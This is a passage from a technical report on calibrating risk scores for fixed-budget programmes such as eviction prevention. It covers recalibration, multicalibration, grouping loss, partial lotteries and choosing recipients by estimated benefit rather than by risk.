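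| Too high near the cut-off, too low far from it | 0.440 | 0.458 | 0.484 | 0.488 |
| Too high everywhere | 0.282 | 0.413 | 0.421 | 0.435 |

The new versions help most when the error near the cut-off goes in the opposite direction from the error elsewhere. They also need more data. With 500 records, the weighted version was no better than ordinary logistic recalibration in the first case, and the constrained version gained only 0.012.

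Mishra and colleagues also corrected the 2013 American heart-risk score, the Pooled Cohort Equations, using a long-running study of several ethnic groups. Ordinary logistic recalibration came close to the highest possible net benefit for all 4,830 eligible participants together, but not for the 538 Black men. At the 7.5% cut-off, ordinary recalibration would have recommended statins to 55% of the Black men who went on to have a heart attack or similar event and 35% of those who did not. The weighted version would have recommended them to 76% and 43%. After adjustment for overfitting, the weighted version had a standardised net benefit of 0.295 (95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.577), compared with 0.165 (−0.082 to 0.411) for ordinary recalibration. The intervals overlap so much that this is only weak evidence that the weighted version is better.

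Both versions keep people in the same order, so they help programmes with a fixed cut-off but don't change who gets the first 100 places on a ranked list.

*Cost-Aware Calibration of Classifiers* addresses a different problem, in which scores that are too low do more harm than scores that are too high. Suppose that underestimating a cancer risk is five times as harmful as overestimating it. A score of 70% then gets a penalty of 0.1 if the true risk is 60%, and 0.5 if it is 80%. Two of the paper's methods choose the scaling numbers that minimise this penalty. The third, MetaCal, trains the model on 100 random resamples of the data, which gives 100 risk estimates for each person. It takes the estimate five-sixths of the way from the lowest to the highest in rank, because underestimates are five times as harmful, and trains a final model to predict it.

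When the original models were decision trees, MetaCal lowered the cost on all five tabular datasets, including from 0.082 to 0.058 on a breast cancer dataset. Ordinary Platt scaling raised the cost on that dataset to 0.097, and was worse than no correction on three of the five. MetaCal was less reliable with random forests, where it raised the cost on a credit-card dataset from 0.060 to 0.125. Isotonic regression did very badly with decision trees, but the comparison may be unfair because it appears to have been fitted to the same records that trained the trees.

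MetaCal raises scores most where the model's estimates are most uncertain, so a programme that ranks people should be careful with it. Suppose all 100 estimates for one tenant are 20%, while another's are spread evenly from 0% to 30%. The second tenant has a lower average, 15%, but gets a score of 25% and moves ahead of the first.

### A shortlist with a guarantee

Sometimes a programme can choose how many people to serve but needs to reach a certain number, k, with the outcome. *Improving Screening Processes via Calibrated Subset Selection* (Wang, Joachims and Gomez Rodriguez, 2022) gives a method for finding a short list that contains at least k qualified candidates on average, with a chosen level of confidence. For the tenants, the qualified candidates are those who would lose their homes without help.

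The method skips recalibration and looks directly for a cut-off. For each possible cut-off, it calculates the share of all past records that are above the cut-off and had the outcome. It then chooses the highest cut-off for which this share is at least

k/m + √(ln(2/α) / (2n)),

where m is the number of candidates, n is the number of past records, and α is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. The square root is a safety margin that allows for chance variation in the records at every cut-off at once.

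Suppose the county wants a list of tenants with at least 40 expected losses, and accepts a 10% chance that the list will fall short. With 10,000 past records, the margin is 0.0122, so the cut-off must reach about 52 losses per 1,000 tenants. Class A accounts for 40 of these, and reaching the other 12 requires about 61 people from class B, so the list has about 161 names instead of 100. With only 1,000 records, the list would have about 294 names.

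A county with exactly 100 places can use the same margin to set a lower bound on the expected losses among the top 100 on its list. With 10,000 records, the best estimate is 40 expected losses, and the county can be 90% confident that there are at least 28.

Wang and colleagues simulated the method on census data, with the target of finding five employed people in a pool of 100 candidates. Their method and a simpler one based on binning reliably met the target. The uncalibrated score, Platt scaling and isotonic regression did not, because they don't include a safety margin. Their method produced shorter lists than binning unless the score was pure noise.

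The guarantee holds on average over many pools, so a particular pool may still contain too few qualified people among its high scorers. Wang and colleagues prove that even a perfectly calibrated score cannot always prevent this. Another version of the method sets a separate target and cut-off for each group, and selects a longer list from groups with less accurate scores or fewer records. This shifts the burden of uncertainty from minority candidates to the decision-maker. But if the number of places is fixed, the extra places for these groups have to come from other applicants.

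### Multicalibration, step by step

The corrections so far give two people with the same original score the same corrected score, unless the two belong to groups that are corrected separately. Multicalibration corrects scores for many groups at once, and a person can belong to several of them. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced it to protect any group that a simple calculation on the data could identify, such as older women who rent in one district.

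The basic procedure, as Jin, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles*, describe one version of it, is a loop:

1. Choose the groups, the score ranges and a tolerance, such as 5 percentage points.
2. For every combination of group and score range, compare the average score with the observed rate.
3. Find the combination with the largest gap, and shift those people's scores to close it.
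4. Recalculate all the gaps, and repeat until none exceeds the tolerance.

The programme has to recalculate the gaps because a shift can move people into another score range, and because groups overlap. For example, raising the scores of tenants in the South also raises the average score of families with children, some of whom live there. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) explains that the programme should save the shifts as a list so that it can apply them to new applicants in the same order.

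For the South's low scores, the groups are the two districts, and each score is its own range. The North has no gaps.

| Combination | People | Score | Observed rate | Gap | Score after round one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South, 0.16 | 50 | 0.16 | 40% | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| South, 0.08 | 100 | 0.08 | 20% | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| South, 0.02 | 350 | 0.02 | 5% | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The first round raises the score for class A in the South to 0.40, the same as for class A in the North. These two groups now fill the 100 places, and the programme reaches 40 expected losses instead of 30. A second round raises the score for class B in the South to 0.20, which would matter if there were more than 100 places. The remaining gap is 3 points, so the procedure stops, although the forecast for all 1,000 tenants is still 10.5 losses too low.

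Some versions of the procedure multiply each gap by the number of people. This makes the gaps for classes A and B in the South equal, at 12 expected losses each. If the procedure corrected class B first, one round would not improve the allocation of the 100 places.

The loop always ends, because each shift lowers the Brier score by the share of people it affects times the square of the gap. The first shift lowers it by 0.05 × 0.24², or about 0.003. Since the Brier score can't fall below zero, the loop can make only a limited number of shifts larger than the tolerance.

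Multicalibration can also correct errors that the overall calibration curve does not show, such as the score of 0.30 that private renters and city renters shared despite their different risks. Ordinary recalibration would leave that score unchanged, but multicalibration with tenants grouped by type of landlord would give the two groups different scores.

### When multicalibration helps

The main difficulty is getting enough records for small groups. With only 50 records for class A in the South, the observed rate could easily fall anywhere from 26% to 54%, and any error in that rate would carry over to the shift. Since the class is only 5% of the population, finding the 370 people needed for a margin of 5 percentage points would take about 7,400 records overall. The theoretical requirements grow even faster as groups shrink. In Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' simplest upper bound, which they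 go on to improve, halving the size of the smallest group multiplies the number of records by 64.

Ordinary training often makes multicalibration unnecessary. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, ran multicalibration algorithms more than 40,000 times on five tabular datasets, covering subjects such as income, mortgages and medical care. They measured calibration error in the worst-affected group. Neural networks, random forests and logistic regression were usually well calibrated in every group without correction, and multicalibration improved them little or not at all. On the medical dataset, it raised the worst-group error of random forests from 0.083 to 0.104.

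Multicalibration helped models that were poorly calibrated to begin with. On the same dataset, it cut the error of naive Bayes, a simple method that treats each piece of evidence as independent, from 0.287 to 0.104. But isotonic regression, which ignores groups and is much easier to use, cut the error to 0.122. Multicalibration was more useful for models that work with images and text, where it reduced the worst-group error in five of six experiments, in one case from 0.07 to 0.02.

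Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that multicalibration need not make predictions less accurate. In practice it can, because records set aside for the correction cannot be used to train the model. On the mortgage data, holding back the amount that gave neural networks the lowest worst-group error reduced their accuracy by about 2%.

Researchers at Meta are more positive. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) replaces the loop with decision trees that predict the outcome from a person's record and current score. Each branch works like a combination of group and score range, so nobody has to list the groups in advance. The method repeats this in rounds and stops when the error on held-back records starts to rise. *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting* (Haimovich, Linder and colleagues, 2026) confirms that this early stopping is necessary.

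On 11 public datasets, MCGrad cut the worst-group error by an average of 56%, compared with 10% for isotonic regression and 1% for the original multicalibration algorithm. In live tests at Meta, it beat Platt scaling on 24 of 27 models. Meta developed MCGrad and reported these results itself, but the size of the datasets explains much of the disagreement with Hansen and colleagues. MCGrad cut the error by 93% on a dataset of 3.2 million people, by 4% on one of 30,000 and by 3% on one of 11,000. Part of this pattern comes from the error measure, which reflects the strength of the evidence for miscalibration and so tends to be larger in big datasets.

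A county with a few thousand records should therefore start with a well-trained model and check the calibration of a few important groups. If one group has a large gap near the cut-off, a single shift like the one for the South may be enough.

### New places and later years

A correction can become outdated as conditions change. Suppose rents rise and every tenant's odds of losing their home go up by half. The true rates become 50%, 27% and 7%, and the expected number of losses rises from 115 to about 156. The old scores are all too low, but the ranking is still right. Raising a by 0.41 while leaving b at 1 corrects the scores exactly.

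A change in the mix of people can also make a score miscalibrated, even if nobody's risk changes. The cruder model gives everyone in classes B and C a score of 8.3%, which is correct when there are 200 people in B and 700 in C. In a city with 400 people in B and 500 in C, the combined rate would be 11.7%. The three-class model would still be calibrated there, because it scores the two classes separately.

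In the heart-risk study, the 2013 score overestimated risk in a new population. It predicted an average 10-year risk of 12.5% for the 538 Black men, but only 7.1% had an event. With that many men, chance would explain a difference of only about 2 percentage points. Part of the gap could come from men who started taking statins during the study. Mishra and colleagues' ordinary logistic recalibration, with a = −0.911 and b = 0.856, turns a score of 12.5% into 7.1%. A doctor could get the same recommendations by keeping the old scores and raising the cut-off from 7.5% to about 13.4%.

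A multicalibrated score still needs updates. Tax and colleagues warn that MCGrad can make predictions worse after conditions change, because its early stopping relies on records from before the change. When they investigated models that MCGrad had made worse, they mostly found mistakes in how engineers had set up the data, such as training and testing on different populations.

How often to update the score depends on how quickly conditions change and how soon the change appears in the records. The tenants' outcomes take a year to observe, so any correction is at least a year out of date. With 1,000 tenants a year, the ratio of observed to expected losses can vary by about 16% by chance. A yearly check would catch a change like the rise in rents, which pushes the ratio to 1.35, but could miss a 5% change for several years. It makes sense to check the ratio every year and adjust *a* when it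 clearly differs from 1. Estimating a new *b* or a separate shift for each district takes more data, so the county may need to combine several years of records.

The programme's success can also distort updated scores. If a place halves a tenant's risk of losing their home, the class A tenants who received places will lose their homes at a rate of 20%. An official who recalibrated on their records would lower class A's score to 0.20, the same as class B's. The next year, the programme would have to draw lots among all 300 tenants in the two classes, and would reach, on average, about 27 tenants who would otherwise lose their homes, instead of 40. Allocating some places by lottery, as Los Angeles does, would avoid this, because the county could update the scores from the records of tenants who missed out.

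## How much a calibrated score can achieve under a fixed budget

With 100 places for the 1,000 tenants, a program reaches 11.5 of the people who would otherwise lose their homes if it uses one calibrated score, and 100 if it uses another. The table divides each score's shortfall from 100 into two parts.

| Calibrated score | Expected losses reached | Missed because different risks share a score | Missed by chance |
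|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% for everyone | 11.5 | 28.5 | 60 |
| True rate of each class | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| Perfect foresight | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is the imaginary model that correctly identifies all 115 tenants who will lose their homes. Here it gives them a score of 1 and everyone else 0, so it is calibrated. Even so, 15 of them don't get a place, because there are only 100.

Giving everyone the same score misses 28.5 losses because it hides the differences between the three classes. With a better model, the county could catch these losses using records it already has, but it would still miss the other 60. It knows that about 40 of the 100 tenants in class A would lose their homes, but its records don't show which 40, so 60 places go to people who would have stayed housed anyway. *The Limits of AI-Driven Allocation* calls this uncertainty aleatoric and stresses that it wastes places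 even when the risk estimates are as good as the records allow.

How much of a tenant's outcome counts as chance depends on the records the county has. Suppose it obtained landlords' rent accounts, and these split class A into 50 tenants with a 70% risk and 50 with a 10% risk. The 100 places would then go to the 50 tenants at 70% and to 50 members of class B, and would reach 45 expected losses. If the accounts had split class A into 60% and 20% instead, the programme would have gained nothing, because the lower-risk half would be at the same risk as class B. More records may also do little to improve prediction. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) points to a growing body of research suggesting that many aspects of people's lives are hard to predict by any method.

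### Grouping loss and the harm it can do

Grouping loss is the variance of true risk among people who share a score. The cruder model gives the same 8.3% score to 200 tenants with a 20% risk and 700 with a 5% risk. Their grouping loss is 0.0039, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points.

The Brier score is the sum of calibration error, grouping loss and the irreducible loss from chance. When everyone is given a score of 11.5%, the calibration error is 0, the grouping loss is 0.0125 and the loss from chance is 0.0893. The three-class score eliminates the grouping loss, which lowers the Brier score to 0.0893.

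Like miscalibration, grouping loss does harm only if it changes decisions. Take a group of people with the same score, and let c be their observed rate, GL their grouping loss and t\* the risk at which serving and refusing someone are equally good. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that treating the whole group alike loses, per person, at most

(U/2) × (√(GL + (c − t\*)²) − |c − t\*|).

U is again the combined loss from the two kinds of mistake, and equals 1 for a programme that deducts a price for each place.

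To see why, suppose that c is below t\*, so the programme refuses the whole group. With U equal to 1, it loses r − t\* on each person whose true risk r is above t\*, and nothing on the others. The average loss per person is half the average distance between r and t\*, minus half the distance between c and t\*. An average distance can't exceed the square root of the average squared distance, which here is GL + (c − t\*)² before taking the root.

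The bound is largest when c equals t\*, where it is half the standard deviation of the true risks, and it shrinks as c moves away from t\*. If c is 0.10 per place, a programme using the cruder model would refuse all 900 tenants who score 8.3%. It should have given places to the 200 in class B, and it loses 0.10 outcomes on each of them, or 20 in total, compared with a bound of 21.5. If c is 0.30, the programme would be right to refuse both classes, so the loss is zero and the bound falls to 4.

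Grouping loss is often at its worst under a fixed budget. When places run out partway through a group with equal scores, the cutoff is that group's own rate, so c equals t\*. If all 1,000 tenants score 11.5%, the standard deviation of their true risks is 0.112, and the bound is half of that per tenant, or 56 outcomes in total. The actual loss with 100 places is 28.5 outcomes, as the table shows.

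True risks are never visible, so an analyst has to estimate grouping loss by dividing people with the same score according to their other records and comparing the observed rates. This detects only differences between the chosen groups. In the hate-speech tests, Perez-Lebel and colleagues used such estimates to predict how much more a model would gain from methods that also used the text than from recalibration alone. The estimates explained about half of the variation in this extra gain, while the AUC, the Brier score and the usual calibration measures explained a tenth or less.

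### More places or better predictions

A county with 200 places could reach 60 expected losses instead of 48.3 by replacing the cruder model with the three-class one. It could also match that result by keeping the cruder model and adding 140 places, since each extra place would go to someone with a score of 8.3%. At Los Angeles's cost of about $12,000 per household, the extra places would cost roughly $1.7 million a year. With only 100 places, switching models would make no difference, because both give every place to class A.

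Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, turn this comparison into a general measure. They consider a programme that tries to reach the worst-off people in a population, such as the 15% who will be unemployed longest. The value of the programme is the share of these people that it reaches. They measure the quality of predictions by R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions explain. The prediction-access ratio is

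the gain from slightly more places, divided by the gain from slightly better predictions.

If adding places for one more percentage point of the population gains twice as much as raising R² by one point, the programme should add the places when they cost less than twice as much as the better predictions.

For normally distributed outcomes, the ratio is provably at least 1 when R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, the worst-off group is between 3% and 50% of the population, and the programme has no more places than there are people in that group. The ratio becomes very large when places are extremely scarce, because a better model can only improve the use of places that exist. Better predictions matter most when R² is close to zero, where allocation without them is almost random, or when R² is close to 1 and there are just enough places for everyone in the worst-off group.

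One study used German administrative records of 274,515 jobseekers to test how many of the long-term unemployed a risk score could reach with a limited number of places. A model trained on people who became unemployed in 2010 and 2011 predicted how long people who became unemployed in 2015 would stay out of work. Its R² was 0.15, which is typical for predictions of this kind. About 15% of cases lasted more than a year, Germany's definition of long-term unemployment. Places for the 10% of jobseekers with the longest predicted unemployment would reach 28% of the long-term unemployed, and places for 25% would reach 56%. To reach three-quarters, the agency would need places for about 40% of all jobseekers, more than twice as many as the number who became long-term unemployed.

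With this model, the ratio was above 1 at most of the capacities an agency might have. A much simpler model, a decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper, reached only 1–8% fewer of the long-term unemployed. An agency could make up that difference by adding places, and caseworkers could follow the tree by hand.

But an agency can't decide what to buy from a ratio above 1 alone, because a point of R² and a point of capacity have different prices, and it may pay for a model once but for places every year. The study also counts no benefit from screening out people who don't need help, so it favours extra places more than a programme with expensive places would.

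The choice of goal can also reverse the answer. Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026), in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, used a survey of 4,694 Ethiopian households to simulate a cash transfer programme. It cost $13 per household to collect the data for predicting poverty, and $100 to make a transfer. They started with data on 20% of households and transfers for 5%, which they consider typical. If the goal was to reach as many households below the poverty line as possible, this split was already about right, and data and transfers should grow together. If the goal instead gave more weight to a dollar received by a poorer household, the programme should spend less on transfers and collect more data first.

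They also studied German jobseekers again, using newer records. Information about a person's past dealings with the employment agency provided most of the benefit of prediction, and adding four other groups of records helped little. An agency that already uses this history may therefore gain more from adding places than from linking more databases.

### Checking people near the cut-off

Better predictions reduce the uncertainty about each person only as far as the records allow, and adding places does not reduce it. A programme can sometimes reduce it further by checking some people directly before it allocates places. *The Limits of AI-Driven Allocation* works out whom to check when there isn't enough money to check everyone.

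Let λ be the risk of the person who would get the last place. If the programme checks somebody with risk r who was due a place, there is a probability of 1 − r that they do not need it. The place then goes to the next person on the list, so the expected gain is (1 − r)λ. If the programme checks somebody with risk r who was going to miss out, there is a probability of r that they need a place and take the last one, so the expected gain is r(1 − λ). The gain falls as r moves away from λ in either direction, so the best people to check are those at the cut-off.

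Suppose the tenants' programme has 200 places, which puts the cut-off in class B, and a caseworker could somehow find out for certain whether a tenant would lose their home.

| Class checked | Gain per check | Losses reached with 50 checks |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 60 |
| A (40% risk) | 0.12 | 66 |
| B (20% risk) | 0.16 | 68 |
| C (5% risk) | 0.04 | 62 |

With more checks, the best group to check widens into a band on both sides of the original cut-off. People above the band get places without a check, and people below it get neither a check nor a place. The paper proves that this holds for any distribution of risk, and that each further check adds less than the one before.

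The top of the band depends on the price of a check. Checking one more person at the top of the band, where the risk is q, saves 1 − q places on average, because that is the chance that an unchecked place would be wasted. If a check costs a tenth as much as a place, the programme should therefore give unchecked places only to people whose risk is above 90%. If it costs half as much, the limit is 50%, and if it costs as much as a place, checking is never worthwhile. A programme that can't afford places for everyone above the limit should spend nothing on checks.

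In one application, landmine clearance in the Colombian municipality of Granada, about 10% of land areas were contaminated and teams could clear 10%. With the best model alone, 39% of the areas selected contained explosives. Checking another 10% of areas, in the best band of scores, raised this to 70%. In an application to US Census data, a programme had places for 30% of people. Checking that many people raised the share of places that went to people with low incomes from 65% to 80%. Random checks with a simpler model gained only 4 percentage points in Colombia and 5 in the census data.

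Both are simulations on data where the true answers were already known. The method also requires that the answer can be known at the time of the check. A field team can find out whether land contains mines, but a home visit can't establish whether a tenant will be homeless in 18 months. A housing programme could still check present facts, such as whether a landlord has filed for eviction, and use them to improve the score.

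### Waiting for more information

A programme that waits until it is clearer who needs help will miss the losses that happen in the meantime. If the tenants' 115 losses are spread evenly over the year, only about 38 remain after eight months. Even with perfect foresight at that point, the programme would reach fewer people than the 40 it can reach on the first day using the three-class score.

Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions*, prove that waiting can make the ranking of people by risk worse. In their model, a programme receives a new sign of each person's risk in every period, such as a missed rent payment, so its estimate for each person improves. But the people at highest risk drop out fastest, because the outcome has already happened to them. They were the easiest to tell apart from everyone else, and those who remain are more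 alike and so harder to rank.

Each new observation adds less than the last, while the harm from these departures grows with the spread of risk in the population. It is therefore best to allocate earlier when risks are very unequal or the budget is large. The model assumes that a person's underlying risk stays the same, so it doesn't cover a tenant whose risk begins with a job loss.

### Averages for neighbourhoods and schools

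Individual scores may be unnecessary if people at high risk live close together. Each of the 100 buildings in the earlier example had the same mix of tenants, so choosing whole buildings was no better than a lottery. Suppose instead that all of class A lived in ten buildings. A county that knew each building's long-run rate could offer places to everyone in those ten and reach 40 expected losses, as many as with individual scores.

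*Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2024) compares two ways for a programme to allocate help. It can pay for individual predictions and help the people predicted to be worst off, or it can help people in the units with the worst averages, such as schools, hospitals or neighbourhoods. The paper gives conditions under which using unit averages does at least as well as using individual predictions.

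In one of the paper's examples, the share of people who don't need help is spread evenly across units from 10% to 90%, with an average of 50%, and the budget covers a tenth of the population. If the programme helps everyone in the worst-off tenth of units, 86% of its places go to people who need them. Perfect individual predictions would raise this to 100%, but they are only worth buying if they cost less than 14% of the budget. With less inequality between units, the 86% would fall towards 50%. A larger budget would also lower it, because the programme would have to move on to better-off units.

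Allocating by unit averages works even better if local staff can avoid giving places to the people who least need them. Teachers can often do this because they know their students. Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues cite research which found that much of the value of Wisconsin's early-warning system for dropout did not require individual risk predictions.

In *Who Pays the RENT?*, Mashiat, Fowler and Das (2025) used eviction records and risk scores for 26,770 residential properties in and around St. Louis to compare two ways of choosing where canvassers go door to door. Canvassers could visit every property in the neighbourhoods with the most recent evictions, or only high-risk properties. In one calculation for St. Louis County, the researchers assumed that a visit lowers the chance of eviction by 30% and that the budget covers three whole neighbourhoods. Under these assumptions, visiting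 high-risk properties would prevent 67 evictions, compared with 12 for visiting whole neighbourhoods.

The 67 and 12 are based on an assumed effect of each visit, not on a trial. But high-risk visits also did much better when Mashiat and colleagues counted the evictions that actually took place at the chosen properties. The main exception was in the County, when the budget was small, travel between neighbourhoods was very expensive, and canvassers had to visit the highest-risk properties first.

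Two differences explain most of the disagreement. The canvassers knock on every door, whereas the local staff in Shirali, Abebe and Hardt can skip people who are doing well. St. Louis's high-risk properties are also widely scattered, even though it is one of the most segregated cities in the United States. Only 8.5% of properties were high-risk, so even a badly affected neighbourhood consists mostly of properties that don't need a visit. Before paying for individual scores, a programme should check how much the outcome rate varies between units and whether anyone inside them can tell who needs help.

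### Near-ties and partial lotteries

A ranked list may give the last place to a tenant who scores 20.1% and refuse one who scores 19.9%. If the scores are exact, swapping the two would worsen the expected result by 0.002 of an outcome. The scores are unlikely to be that precise, since even a rate based on 200 past cases could easily be off by 6 percentage points. A lottery among people with such close scores would do almost as well as the ranking, and it avoids using a meaningless difference to decide who gets a place.

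Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue for going further. They start from the philosopher John Broome's view that people can have a claim to a good, meaning that fairness requires others to take their case into account. When two people have equal claims to one kidney, fairness requires giving them equal chances of receiving it. Broome finds it implausible that someone with an only slightly weaker claim should have no chance, so he favours a lottery in which people with stronger claims have better odds.

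Jain and colleagues also argue that a model will be wrong about some people, and that a strict ranking gives those people no chance of escaping the mistake. They say the harm is greater when many organisations use the same or similar models, because the same people may then be refused everywhere. In their simulations, some lotteries cut the share of people refused by every organisation by more than 20% while lowering expected benefit by about 2 percentage points.

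One study compared a partial lottery with allocation strictly by score, using Swiss data from 2003 on 78,294 jobseekers who had not received assistance. The aim was to support people who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year, and 44% of the jobseekers were. There were places for a quarter of them. When the highest scores got all the places, 63.3% of places went to people who stayed unemployed for at least a year, on average across three types of model. In the partial lottery, the top eighth of jobseekers received half of the places outright, and the next quarter entered a weighted draw for the rest. This lowered the share by only 0.8 percentage points.

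In another version, Jain and colleagues trained 11 models on different halves of the training data and used disagreement between them to decide who entered the lottery. People whom every model ranked in the top quarter got a place. People whom only some models ranked there entered the lottery, with better odds the more models ranked them there. With one type of model, this method allocated 32% of the places by lottery and lost 0.2 points, compared with 0.6 points for a lottery of the same size among the people closest to the cut-off.

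The main objection to a lottery is that it can pass over somebody at much higher risk. Jain and colleagues discuss a version from the philosopher Brad Hooker, who argues that it would be very unfair for someone with a weak claim to win a lottery against someone with a far stronger one. They imagine a kidney going to a patient with a 1% chance of survival instead of one with a 99% chance. They respond with a partial lottery, which gives places directly to the people with the strongest claims and leaves those with the weakest out of the draw.

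In the tenant example, a narrow lottery reaches more of the expected losses than a broad one. If the programme drew all 100 places from all 1,000 tenants, with odds in proportion to their scores, about 33 places would go to class C, and the programme would reach about 21 expected losses instead of 40. A partial lottery in the Swiss style would give 50 places to class A outright, then draw the other 50 from the rest of class A and 50 members of class B. It would reach about 36 expected losses. The remaining shortfall of 4 arises because the cut-off for 100 places lies between a 40% risk and a 20% risk. With 150 places, the cut-off would fall inside class B, and a lottery among its members would not reduce the expected losses reached.

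Jain and colleagues suggest that the benefit lost to a lottery may not be real, because predictions are so uncertain. That is true only if people just above the cut-off are no more likely to have the outcome than people just below it, which the fixed-budget check can test. In the Swiss data, the difference in risk was small. Where it is large, a tenant who loses a place in the draw can reasonably complain that the county knew they were at greater risk.

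## When the people at highest risk are not those helped most

A tenant who would otherwise lose their home may still lose it after being given a place in a programme. To prevent as many losses as possible, the programme needs to know how much a place would lower each person's risk, as well as how high that risk is.

Let Y(0) be a person's outcome without help and Y(1) their outcome with it. The scores in earlier sections estimate

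risk without help = E[Y(0) | x],

where x is what the programme knows about the person. The benefit of a place is the reduction in risk that it brings:

benefit = E[Y(0) − Y(1) | x].

Suppose a place in an assistance program would lower Carla's risk of eviction from 60% to 58% and David's from 30% to 15%. Carla may owe so much rent that a grant would only delay her eviction, while David has missed just one month. Ranking tenants by a perfectly calibrated risk score would put Carla first, but 100 places would prevent about 2 evictions among tenants like her and about 15 among tenants like David. The scores correctly predict what happens without help, so checking them against those outcomes would not reveal the problem.

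### When ranking by risk works

Giving places to the tenants at highest risk prevents the most losses if tenants at higher risk benefit more from a place. The table shows three ways a place might affect the tenants, assuming there are 100 places.

| Effect of a place | Benefit in A, B and C (points) | Losses prevented, by risk | By lottery | At best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every risk | 20, 10, 2.5 | 20 | 5.75 | 20 |
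| Lowers every risk by 4 points | 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Works best for class B | 4, 10, 1 | 4 | 3.1 | 10 |

Ranking by risk is also right if help almost always works, because the benefit then nearly equals the risk. Liu, Raji and colleagues suggest that this could be true of Los Angeles's homelessness prevention if its cash payments are effective enough.

Programmes often assume that the people at highest risk benefit most from help. *Non-parametric assessment of the calibration of individualized treatment effects* (Sadatsafavi, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) points out that doctors commonly offer treatment to high-risk patients without evidence that these patients benefit more. Black and colleagues found that in Kentucky's unemployment system, the predicted time claimants would spend on benefits was generally unrelated to how much the compulsory services helped them.

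### Evidence from five trials

In *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, Sharma and Wilder (2025) used data from five randomised trials to compare choosing people by risk with choosing them by estimated benefit. For each trial, they trained one model on people who received no help, to predict outcomes without it, and another on people who did and didn't receive help, to predict its benefit. They then used each model to select people from participants kept out of the training data, and estimated how much help improved the average outcome of those selected.

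| Trial | People | Help | Outcome | Benefit compared with risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very poor households in India | 796 | Large one-off grant | Household spending | No clear difference |
| American job training | 722 | Training programme | Income in 1978 | Better, but uncertain |
| Surgery patients | 236 | Liquorice gargle | Throat pain after 4 hours | No clear difference |
| Patients with chronic headaches | 401 | Acupuncture | Severity after a year | No clear difference |
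| Tennessee kindergartens | 3,712 | Smaller classes | Test scores | Clearly better |

In most of the five trials, people at higher risk seemed to benefit more, but the estimates were very uncertain. Job training appeared to help people about equally whatever their predicted income. Choosing people by risk tended to do better than choosing them at random, though the confidence intervals overlapped in every trial.

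Sharma and Wilder then let the benefit model see part of the outcomes in advance, to imitate much better predictions. Choosing by benefit now did clearly better in every trial. This probably exaggerates the advantage, because they used the same noisy estimates both to select people and to measure their gains. Some of those selected would have been people who did well by chance, just as the worst buildings in the earlier example had a bad year by chance.

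They also removed data selectively to imitate the bias in records from outside a trial. When benefits were otherwise easy to predict, allocating by even fairly biased estimates of benefit usually did at least as well as allocating by risk. The main obstacle to allocating by benefit was therefore having too little data, or data that were of too little use in predicting who would benefit.

Benefit is harder to estimate than risk because it is the difference between two rates. Suppose a place halves every tenant's risk, so that ranking by risk is correct. The county runs a trial with 50 helped and 50 unhelped tenants in each of classes A and B. The true benefit is 20 percentage points in class A and 10 in class B. Ranking by estimated benefit would wrongly put class B first in about one trial in five, while ranking by the unhelped tenants' estimated risk would do so in only about one in 80.

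But noisy estimates of benefit can still be better than accurate estimates of risk. If a place lowers risk by 4 points in class A and 10 points in class B, estimates from the same trial would rank class B first about seven times in ten, while ranking by risk would nearly always put class A first.

### Calibrating estimates of benefit

An estimate of benefit is calibrated if people with a predicted benefit of 10 points gain 10 points on average. Nobody can observe one person's benefit, because each person either gets help or doesn't. In a randomised trial, however, researchers can compare people who have the same predicted benefit. Sadatsafavi and colleagues express the condition as

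E[Y | no help, δ = z] − E[Y | help, δ = z] = z,

where δ is the predicted benefit. Among people with a δ of 0.10, for example, the outcome might occur in 30% of those without help and 20% of those with it.

Predicted benefits can be calibrated even when the predicted risks are wrong. If a model predicts that risk will fall from 50% to 40% and it actually falls from 40% to 30%, the predicted benefit of 10 points is right, but both predicted risks are 10 points too high.

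Sadatsafavi and colleagues check calibration without grouping or smoothing the data. They sort the participants by predicted benefit and plot a running total of the errors, much like the cumulative plots for risk scores. If the predictions are calibrated, the total moves up and down like a random walk, and the known properties of random walks give a p-value. An arch in the plot means the predictions are too extreme.

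A programme needs a calibrated scale, not just a ranking, when several services compete for the same money. *Learning Who Benefits Most* (Zaccagnino, Girolamo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed for Italian health authorities that scores each possible pairing of a patient and a service, such as remote monitoring or home-based support. External clinical rules determine who is eligible. The scores give only an order, so the system uses separate data to convert them into expected benefits, without changing the order of patients within a service. Officials can use these estimates to set a minimum benefit and divide limited capacity between services.

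Zaccagnino and colleagues tested the system only on simulated treatments and outcomes, partly with real patient records from Benevento. The system recommends the service with the highest predicted benefit for each patient, so it could overestimate its gains in the way Bastani and colleagues described for refugee placement.

### Serving people who gain less

If the county has one place left, there is a moral case for giving it to Carla even though David would gain more. She is much closer to losing her home, and many people think those in greatest need have the strongest claim to public help. She may also gain less because the programme was designed for people with simpler problems, in which case choosing by benefit would add to her disadvantage.

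It could also widen differences between groups. Liu, Raji and colleagues estimated that supervised release before trial in Cook County, Illinois, reduced missed court dates more for white non-Hispanic defendants than for Black or white Hispanic defendants. They caution that their analysis is too limited to settle policy.

One reply is that the county can give extra weight to people in greater need and still consider how much they gain. Each point of reduction in Carla's risk could count for more than a point in David's, but it would have to count for more than 7.5 times as much for her to come first.

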